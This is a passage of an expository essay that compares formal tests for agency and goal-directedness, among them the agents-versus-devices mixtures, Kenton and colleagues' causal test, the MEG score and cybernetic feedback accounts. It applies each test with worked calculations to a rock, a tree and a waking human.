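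The last triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device mixture scores 64.49, where lower is better. An agent mixture scores 92.14 if each agent keeps one goal throughout, but 30.30 if agents can occasionally change goals. Whether the triangle counts as a device or an agent therefore depends on whether the theorist allows for changes of goal. Explaining the woman's behaviour would require the same allowance, since people routinely change goals.

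### A rock on the grid

The following calculation applies Orseau and colleagues' formulas to a rock on the grid, a case they did not include. Their four moves do not include doing nothing, so the calculation adds a fifth action, "stay". Suppose that a rock stays for 100 steps and nothing around it changes, so the device has only one context to react to.

For each context, their device formula is

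(A − 1)! × T₁! × … × T_A! / (T + A − 1)!,

where A is the number of available actions, T₁ to T_A are the numbers of times the system took each of them, and T is the total. For the rock this is 4! × 100! / 104! = 24 / 110,355,024, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The number is easier to understand one step at a time. At the start the mixture has no idea which of the five actions to expect, so it gives the first "stay" a probability of 1/5. It then learns from the record, giving the second 2/6, the third 3/7, and the hundredth 100/104. The product of these fractions is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

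If "stay put" is a possible goal, staying is always the best action for an agent with that goal, and the only thing to learn is how often the agent makes mistakes. The probabilities of each successive stay are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 100/101, and their product is 1/101. If "stay put" is one of five equally weighted goals, the probability under the agent mixture is about 1/505, or 2.0 × 10⁻³. This is about 9,100 times the device figure, so the probability that the rock is an agent is about 99.99 per cent.

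If the list contains only the four balloons, staying is always a mistake. Assuming there is a single best move towards each balloon, the agent mixture falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁶³ and the rock is certainly a device. The rock does the same thing in both calculations, which differ only in whether the list includes "stay put".

"Stay put" is sometimes a goal, for instance of a protester sitting in a road. A theorist who leaves it off the list of goals because rocks would otherwise count as agents is assuming from the start that rocks are not agents. Watching the rock for longer doesn't help, because the odds in favour of agency rise to about 8 million to one after 1,000 steps.

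The odds favour agency so heavily because the device mixture initially favours no particular action, while one-fifth of the agent mixture already favours staying. A fairer mixture would give extra weight to devices with short programs. One standard choice, which Orseau and colleagues discuss, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). If "always stay" takes 10 bits, the device mixture is at least 1/1,024, and the odds in favour of agency drop from 9,100 to one to about two to one. If it takes 8 bits, the mixture is at least 1/256, and the odds are about two to one against agency. The 10-bit device also overtakes the agent if the rock stays for a little over 200 steps, but only because the agent formula keeps allowing for errors that the rock never makes. Giving some weight to agents that are always right could remove that advantage.

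### The choice of language

Whether "always stay" takes 8 bits or 10 depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for repeating an action shortens the descriptions of many devices, while one with a built-in planner shortens the descriptions of goals. The choice of language doesn't seem to reflect any fact about the rock.

Theorists often hope to avoid this problem by allowing every possible program. Solomonoff's prior does this, weighting each program by its length as above. With enough data, the choice of language then matters little for prediction, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another, which adds only a fixed number of bits. But Orseau and colleagues remark that the same fact undermines their comparison. The devices include an interpreter for agents, which takes a description of any agent, works out what that agent would do,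 and does it. So describing something as a device takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent, and that number is the length of the interpreter.

Suppose the interpreter is 500 bits long. Then no matter how long we watch the woman, the agent mixture can beat the device mixture by at most a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁰. This limit is huge, but it depends on the language and not on her. A similar limit applies in the other direction if the agent mixture allows every computable goal and includes agents that never err, because the trivial utility function turns any deterministic device into an agent whose description is only a few bits longer.

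The limits matter less if the observer also counts computing time, since a device that has to simulate a planner is slow. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that does this, called the speed prior, but note that it can overcorrect. Their set-up doesn't count the agent's planning time but does count the computing time of a device that behaves the same way, so "everything may look like an agent". They suggest compensating with a penalty on goals, for instance by giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). That would presumably help, but they don't explain why the factor in the exponent should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, which makes it another arbitrary threshold.

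A more principled remedy is to count the planner as part of the goal-based description's length. The rock's goal-based description is then longer than its mechanical one, because it needs both "stay" and a procedure for working out how to stay, while the mechanical rule needs only "stay". The woman's goal-based description is still the shorter one, because one procedure and a few goals replace a vast table of responses. But if every program counts as a device, the best device for describing her will be the program that contains the planner and her goals. We then can't identify agents by comparing them with devices, and must instead decide whether the shortest program for a system has a part that we should recognise as a goal.

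### Comparing a system with chance

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Appel define a measure, g, that doesn't need a separate class of devices. A program has a high g if few randomly chosen policies would serve a given goal as well as the program does. A deduction for the length of the goal's description keeps trivial goals from scoring well. In reply to the LessWrong question *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, Kosoy wrote that other agents are programs that the universe is running and that have a high g.

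A score based on the same idea, but much simpler than Kosoy's theory, shows the effect of subtracting the length of the goal's description. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of random policies that do at least as well as the system, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal. If a system produces a patternless sequence of 100 outputs, each one of five actions, its trivial utility function rewards exactly that sequence. A random policy would match the sequence with probability 5⁻¹⁰⁰, which is worth about 232 bits, but writing the sequence down also takes about 232 bits, so the score is roughly zero, as it should be.

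The rock scores higher. A random policy would also stay for all 100 steps with probability 5⁻¹⁰⁰, but "stay put" might take only 10 bits to describe, so the rock scores about 222. This seems absurd, and it happens because random actions are a poor baseline for a rock. If we instead draw policies by writing random programs, "always stay" turns up with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰. The first term is then at most 10 bits, and the rock scores zero or less. So this approach also excludes the rock if the theorist chooses a baseline that already includes simple mechanical behaviour.

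Kosoy's theory applies g to programs rather than to lumps of matter, so anyone scoring a rock must first establish which programs it runs. Kosoy and Appel define a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that takes a joint hypothesis about physics and computation and determines which computations the universe carries out. It requires uncertainty to which the observer assigns no definite probability. According to a comment under the post, if the operation used ordinary probabilities, it would imply that more or less all programs are always running, and so would not help establish which ones the rock runs.

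The theory has a separate difficulty with humans. It requires, roughly, that an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer computations. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, but people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. In the comments under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a reader asked how the theory could then model humans as agents. The reply began with "I don't know" and listed some possible ways to resolve the conflict. A surprising classification of trees may be acceptable in a theory of agency, but the theory does need to count waking humans as agents.

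### Every policy is the best policy for something

The Bayesian comparison assumes that agents behave differently from other things. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a reason to doubt this. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy and wants to know which goals and beliefs would make it rational. The theorist represents these goals and beliefs with an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensory inputs, and produces a hidden signal of success or failure at each step. The system's goal is to succeed at least once. If the policy is optimal for some environment of this kind, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed.

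Every policy is optimal for at least one environment. If a policy is uniquely optimal, the goal and beliefs fix the behaviour completely. McGregor and colleagues find that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. For each deterministic policy, there is an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, each of which would do equally well, so it is never the only best policy. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the formal treatment.

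Uniqueness would be a poor test of agency. A perfectly predictable rock would pass, and the woman would fail if chance played any part in whether she chose the red carton or the blue one.

Requiring that a system's beliefs change sensibly with experience does not exclude the rock. If a policy is optimal for one environment, then after any possible experience it remains optimal for an updated version of that environment, so the rock's imaginary beliefs also update sensibly. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded, because a second success is worth nothing. For example, suppose the system has probably succeeded already and is now in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. There is a small chance that it failed and is in situation Y, where it needs action B. If it can't tell X from Y, it should choose B.

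McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to overcome it. *Agents and Devices* never claimed that only agents have goal-based descriptions, so the result does not refute it, but it does mean that the approach must rely entirely on the weights it gives to goals and devices to distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework cannot identify the better or more natural readings, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and other resources. That seems plausible, since a system with little memory cannot store a response to every situation.

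Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This test uses more information than behaviour alone, but McGregor and colleagues note that the conditions for a related kind of interpretation are fairly weak, and that such interpretations are not unique.

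### Verdicts on the rock, the tree and the waking human

A rock is not an agent if a goal-based explanation has to improve on the best mechanical one after counting the complexity of its planner. This test doesn't rely on resemblance to people, and it explains why treating a lectern as an agent is a mistake. However, the theorist must allow simple mechanisms to have low complexity, since the grid-world formulas make the rock an agent as soon as "stay put" is included among the possible goals.

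The same formulas favour treating a tree's shoot as an agent. Suppose that light comes from the left, the right or overhead, and the shoot always grows towards it, over 90 steps with 30 in each position. The device mixture has to learn a separate reaction to each position, so it gives this growth a probability of (1/496)³, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹. If "reach the light" is one of five goals, the agent mixture gives it about 1/455, which makes the odds in favour of agency roughly 270,000 to one. But "grow towards the brighter side" is about as short as "get as much light as possible", so a prior that favours short programs makes the shoot a borderline case, like the thermostat. Bennett's condition gives more support for counting the whole tree as an agent, because its shoots, roots and healing wounds work by different mechanisms that all help to keep it alive.

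A waking human counts most clearly as an agent when the record of her behaviour is long and varied. A few goals and some knowledge of the neighbourhood predict the woman's trips to the shop, her detour when the road is closed and her phone call when the shop is shut. No similarly short list of reactions would predict all of these. Over a short record, the case for calling her an agent may be no stronger than it is for the triangle. For example, if she paces in circles for 25 steps while waiting for the kettle, the grid-world test classifies her as a device.

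## Testing whether behaviour changes when its effects change

A protester sitting in a road and a rock lying in it may behave identically for hours. A theorist who compares goal-based and mechanical explanations of that behaviour can tell the protester from the rock only by the weights given to goals and devices beforehand. But an experimenter could divert the traffic, so that neither blocks anything, and announce the change. The protester would probably get up and sit somewhere else, while the rock would stay.

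*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

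Kenton and colleagues argue that the calculation in *Agents and Devices* could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. They also point out that the calculation has little data to use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since a description of the choice is about as short as any explanation of it.

### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Experimenters find the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. Changing the air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the pressure, so the arrow runs from the pressure to the needle. In a larger graph, experimenters test for an arrow between two variables by varying the first and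 watching the second while holding all the others fixed.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The best choice changes if an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese:

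| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The numbers p and q describe how one variable depends on another. Kenton and colleagues call this dependence a mechanism, and they add each mechanism to the graph as a separate variable. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. If changing p or q changes the policy, they draw an arrow from the mechanism that number describes to the mechanism of D. Ordinary causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in high countries and low ones.

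The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, but a theory that mentions knowledge already assumes something close to agency. Kenton and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by repeating the situation many times. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a routine, she changes only that occasion. To intervene on the mechanism, she has to move the cheese on every occasion and then measure what the mouse does once its behaviour has stopped changing. She can do the same with a rock and a thousand pipes, without deciding whether the rock knows anything.

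### How the procedure labels decisions and goals

An arrow between mechanisms is not enough to make something a decision. Kenton and colleagues look for a special kind of arrow, which they call terminal. Suppose the policy at D responds to changes in the mechanism of some variable W. The arrow is terminal if two conditions hold:

- D's policy still responds after the experimenter has cut W off from everything that W affects.
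- D's policy no longer responds after the experimenter has cut D off from everything that D affects.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. The arrow from the cheese is terminal, because nothing lies beyond the cheese in the mouse's graph to cut, and the mouse responds to where the cheese is. The mouse would have no reason to keep adapting, though, if the floor threw it left or right at random whatever it chose. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the floor is if it gets the cheese regardless of its position. So the mouse is after the cheese, and its position matters only as a means. Similarly, the woman who has run out of milk cares which bus goes to the shop, but would stop caring if someone delivered milk to her door.

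Some things without goals also respond to changes in their effects. If somebody widens a lake's outlet, more water leaves at each level, and the lake settles at a lower one. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss lakes, but their conditions exclude this one. Unlike the mouse, which stops responding once its choice makes no difference, the lake keeps responding when its level no longer affects the outflow. If a pump removes a fixed amount of water whatever the level, for example, adjusting the pump still changes the level.

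Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions have terminal arrows running into their mechanisms. The proof uses the second of these to show that nothing else is labelled a decision, so it can't be evidence that only agents adapt in this way. Under weaker assumptions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also produce false positives. We have to check case by case whether a process that nobody would call an agent meets both conditions.

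### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 19 degrees, and somebody replaces the heater with an air conditioner. At 17 degrees the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner never turns off. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because its policy stays the same when its effect reverses.

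A thermostat keeps the same rule, "on below 19 degrees", after smaller changes, such as someone leaving a window open. The heating then runs for more hours, but this looks like a new policy only to someone who leaves room temperature out of the thermostat's inputs. Even then, the thermostat would fail in the same way as the lake, because its running time would still follow the room's temperature if it had no power to warm the room.

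If the thermostat's designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would presumably have wired it the other way. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy no longer adapts. They emphasise that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

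This is true of the thermostat, but it is a strange reason to call the combination an agent. A mug together with its potter also adapts, as does a doorstop together with the person who chose it, but the person does all the adapting. By this reasoning, any object becomes part of an agent if the theorist counts it together with a human.

zac_kenton (2022), in a post also called *Discovering Agents*, presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Ryan Carey asked in the comments whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions had objectively right answers, and thought that the clear definition mainly revealed how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that evolution would have given humans other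 reflexes if their surroundings had been different, and that a reflex is in this sense "an agentic decision by evolution". He placed the ant's behaviour in the same category. But he also wanted a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt called his thoughts on this half-developed.

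### The tree and its ancestors

The distinction between proper and inherited agency matters for the tree. Suppose a shoot grows towards the brighter side, and an experimenter places screens so that growing that way always leads into deep shade. If the shoot still grows that way, it resembles the thermostat with the cooling machine. A shoot with such a fixed rule is not an agent by the causal test, but experiments are needed to find out whether real plants are this inflexible.

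A tree's lineage may well be an agent. Trees that grew into the shade would leave fewer offspring, and after enough generations most shoots might grow the other way. Both of Kenton and colleagues' conditions seem to hold, with growth as the decision and offspring as the utility. If growth had no effect on anything, natural selection would not respond to where the light was. Light is only a means to offspring, because selection would not favour reaching it if doing so did not affect their number. The optimality assumption holds only roughly, since selection is slow and often gets stuck with poor solutions.

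Adding a rock's history does not make the rock an agent, because lava cools into the same rocks whether the pipes in the world are wide or narrow. By including the creation process, a theorist can therefore count the tree and exclude the naturally formed rock without mentioning people. But the agent is then a process that has lasted for millions of years, rather than the tree in the garden.

The definition also doesn't set a time limit for adapting. The woman changes her plans within a minute of reading a notice on the shop door. The mouse may need dozens of trials, and the lineage of trees perhaps thousands of generations. A limit of one lifetime would exclude the lineage, and it seems natural to people who think of agents as individuals, but the definition doesn't require it.

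### Variables that the modeller leaves out

A rock can still count as making a decision if the modeller leaves a variable out of the graph. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer somebody builds, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its utility. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision aimed at correct readings, because a change of temperature scale would still lead to a different thermometer. If she leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint's goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer.

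Suppose, similarly, that a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, and would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe. If a modeller includes only the size of the rock and the flow of water, the size adapts to the pipe and is labelled a "decision". Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels make sense only relative to a choice of variables, which they call a frame. zac_kenton expected that grouping variables more coarsely would not usually change whether a system contains any agency, though it could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. That may be right about the rock and the plumber together, since the plumber is an agent. But the question about rocks and trees is which thing is the agent, and the choice of variables affects the answer.

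### Measuring how goal-directed a choice is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no label with a score. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw the same causal system with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The new score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), doesn't need these variables. The better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, the higher its MEG.

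A goal alone doesn't yield a prediction, because agents differ in competence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. At each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still achieves that utility. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its success rate. They then find which of these model policies best predicts the actual choices, and compare it with a prediction that treats all options as equally likely. If π is the actual policy, m a model policy and n the number of options at a choice D, then

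MEG = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(D | inputs) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the choices and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The model policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Evidence accumulates over repeated choices, so if the mouse goes to the cheese 16 times out of 20, the goal-based model makes this record about 47 times as probable as random guessing does.

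A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues point out that multiplying the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance would separate seeking from avoiding, but they use the unsigned score for simplicity. They also prove that doubling every utility, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the score.

MEG cannot exceed the sum of ln n over all the choices, where n is the number of actions available at each choice. A system with one available action therefore has a maximum MEG of ln 1 = 0. The goal-based model and random guessing both predict that action with certainty, so assuming a goal doesn't improve the prediction. This seems a satisfying reason not to count a rock as an agent.

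### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left square, and its goal is the top right square. At each step, there is a 0.3 probability that wind pushes it one extra square up. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In the first experiment, the agent made a share of its moves at random and otherwise made the best move. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for the environment's own rewards. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over positions that best predicted the moves.

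| Share of random moves | MEG for the environment's rewards | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random, as they should. But the score for the environment's rewards is already very low when only 10 per cent of moves are random, whereas an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably partly because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a step.

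In the second experiment the agent always moved optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. MEG for the true rewards fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. The overall fall occurred because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The best utility function found scored 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4. These scores stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its route better than the true one. The one-square score of 34.3 can be lower than the 37.8 for the true rewards because the search gives only a lower bound and may miss the best utility function.

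The experiments suggest that the score behaves roughly as intended on policies that the experimenters built themselves. They also show that the score favours narrow goals. This makes it harder to exclude rocks, because a rock can be described as having the goal of being exactly where it is, and no goal is narrower than that.

### A maze without cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives three examples meant to challenge MEG. MacDermott and colleagues may be able to answer all three with their proposition that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If no choice changes the expected utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility, so the most random policy picks uniformly among the options and the MEG score is zero.

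In one example, a mouse wanders at random through a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard think this makes the definition too permissive, because every agent would be directed at everything it cannot influence. Under the proposition, the mouse scores zero, which answers the objection in one sense. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese, and the score does not show that the mouse isn't looking for any. MacDermott and colleagues could accept this, since they regard MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence for goals is not necessarily a lack of goals.

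The mouse's score of zero also depends on taking "gets the cheese" as the target. A hungry mouse might search each corridor once, while a well-fed one lingers near the entrance. If the variables include how much of the maze the mouse has covered, the searching mouse can score well above zero. Similarly, the prisoner in a locked cell has zero MEG for being outside, however much he wants to leave. The causal test does better in both cases because an experimenter can put cheese in the maze, or unlock the cell, and see how the mouse or prisoner responds.

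Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, and imagine that it craves cheese. Since the stone can do only one thing, its behaviour is both optimal and random. They grant that the proposition may already deal with this case. It does if "stay" is the only option, but the modeller might list "left", "right" and "stay", as she might for a mouse. The stone then never gets the cheese, just like something that wanted to avoid it. The most random policy that always avoids the cheese divides its choices equally between staying and going the wrong way, so it gives "stay" a probability of a half, compared with a third for guessing. The stone therefore scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41 nats for avoiding cheese. With the same three options, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise away from it, scores 0.46.

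The last example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proposition applies depends on what "affecting the utility function" means. If the target is ending up in the hole, the mouse can't affect it and scores zero. It also scores zero if the graph includes the different routes but gives them equal utility, because every policy then has the same expected utility. But if the mouse can affect when it arrives, and the theorist allows utility functions over arrival times, a mouse that runs straight for the hole can have a positive score. Whether the mouse counts as trying to reach the hole therefore depends on whether the theorist treats arriving sooner as a different outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this and other cases that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

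### Which actions a rock has

The stone's score depends even more on the list of actions if the target is its position. If the actions are "left", "right" and "stay", being in the middle square is a possible goal, and only staying achieves it. The stone then gets the maximum score of ln 3 = 1.10 nats at every step. With five actions, as in the earlier grid calculation, it would score 100 × ln 5, or about 161 nats, over 100 steps. With one action it scores zero, although the stone does the same thing in all three cases.

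MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, so they recommend measuring effects on the world instead. This helps more with a person than with a rock. A person's movements and their results can vary independently, whereas a rock's staying put is nearly the same fact as its being in the same place.

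The theorist could leave "left" off the rock's list because a rock can't choose to go left, but would then need a rule for what a system can do that doesn't rely on already knowing which systems choose. If "can" means "is physically possible given the exact state of the system and its surroundings", then in a deterministic world the woman also has only one available action at each moment, and she scores zero too. If it means "would do in response to some input", the rock can move, since it rolls when pushed hard enough. Rajcic and Søgaard mention another approach, which first estimates what a system is capable of in controlled conditions and then measures how fully it uses those capabilities for a task. That might justify giving the rock a short list, if the theorist can explain why rolling when pushed isn't one of its capabilities.

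The causal test excludes the rock without settling this. The rock's position does not respond when an experimenter changes the effects of being in each place, even if the graph allows it to be in any of five places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG to behaviour under interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

### The rock, the tree and the waking human

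A rock that formed naturally is not an agent by the causal test, whether or not it resembles a person. But if somebody chose the rock, a model that leaves out the chooser can make the rock's size or position look like a decision. MEG excludes a rock only if the theorist lists just one possible action for it, so the MEG score can't be the reason for excluding it.

If the tree's growth follows fixed rules, the tree is not an agent by the causal test, though its lineage probably is. MEG is more generous to the tree itself, giving a shoot that always grows towards light from the left, the right or overhead a score of 1.10 nats per step for reaching the light. The stone gets the same score for staying in the middle square, so a theorist who wants to count the tree but not the stone as an agent needs the causal test or a better account of available actions.

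Waking humans are agents by the causal test because they usually change what they do when they learn, often simply by being told, that its consequences have changed. Kenton and colleagues add that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". Even when people know about a change, habit can delay their response, as when someone who has moved house reaches for the old light switch for weeks. Strictly applied, the conditions are too demanding even for ordinary human behaviour. A gambler may blow harder on the dice when the stakes rise, although he knows it makes no difference. His blowing responds to the stakes but doesn't affect the result, so it is not a decision by Kenton and colleagues' conditions. To count him as an agent, the theorist has to look at his other choices, such as how much he bets.

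## Reaching the same end from many starting points

A woman who has run out of milk takes another road to the shop if the usual one has flooded, and walks back if a friend drops her at the wrong end of town. Wherever she starts and whatever gets in her way, she tends to end up at a shop. Several theories hold that pursuing a goal consists of this kind of persistence. An observer can test for it without knowing what she is thinking or how her body works, and can run the same test on a torpedo, a tree or a rock.

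### Purpose as the correction of errors

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose in a way that covers both people and machines. The essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

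On their definition, a thing behaves whenever it changes in relation to its surroundings. The behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock does not, despite its regularity, because its movement has no final condition.

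Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may interpret" is vague and use negative feedback to make the idea more exact. In negative feedback, a thing's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next, in a way that tends to reduce that distance. For example, a torpedo turns left when its target moves left. A machine that overcorrects will swing further each time and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The resemblance is striking, but it is an analogy, not an experimental result.

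Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones "behaves" on this definition. That alone is a minor problem, since a rock in a stream supplies none of the energy and its behaviour is therefore passive. His better-known objection is that people can pursue goals that do not exist, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point. The woman may search every shelf of a shop that has sold out of milk, and alchemists spent years looking for a stone that would turn lead into gold, but no signals can come from milk that isn't there or a stone that never existed.

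*Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of goals and functions, treats failure to reach a goal as the most serious problem for cybernetic accounts. A defender can appeal to what would have happened and say that the woman would have stopped searching if she had found some milk. But a marble that falls through a hole in a bowl would also have stopped at the bottom if there had been no hole. The defender could instead say that the woman compares what she sees with a representation of milk in her brain. This is plausible, but it gives up on defining purpose without looking inside the system. *Teleology* itself favours powers that are directed at ends by their nature, which means no longer trying to explain that direction in other terms.

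### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the cybernetic account using two conditions, plasticity and persistence. A system's behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from the goal. In Nagel's formal version, a system has several parts and a goal state G. If one part changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change to compensate.

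Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates this with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, and its muscles adjust how fast they release it. But a marble in a bowl also meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom from any side and goes back there after a push. Nagel didn't want to count it, because "well nigh all processes" would then be goal-directed and the term would distinguish nothing.

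Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau considers the possible readings of this condition and uses pendulums as counterexamples to several of them. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature qualifies. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. Nagel later required that the system's own structure, and not only the laws of nature, balance the disturbance against the correction. A steam engine's governor passes this test because it stops regulating the speed when disconnected, but a bowl passes too, because it stops returning the marble when smashed.

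Bedau concludes that the marble fails to be goal-directed because returning to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good, not because the system is too simple. If a creature had an organ made of a marble in a bowl that helped it keep its balance, the same motion would be part of a goal-directed system. A plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath both need water to continue, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant can be better or worse off.

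This rule separates the rock from the tree and the woman without mentioning people. However, Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and stones do not would require a theory of value. He relies instead on the view being widely shared, so until someone supplies that theory, the rule depends on the intuition it is supposed to replace.

We could also exclude the marble by distinguishing active from passive behaviour. Whoever pushes it up the side of the bowl supplies the energy for it to roll back, whereas the woman uses energy from the breakfast she ate and a tree uses sugar it stored earlier. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the wind carries it. A vulture that soars towards a carcass is surely pursuing something, so we can't use the source of the energy to decide whether something is pursuing a goal.

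*Teleology* raises the simpler possibility of accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. The marble recovers from pushes inside the bowl and from almost nothing else, while a homing missile recovers from a much wider range of disturbances.

### Optimising systems

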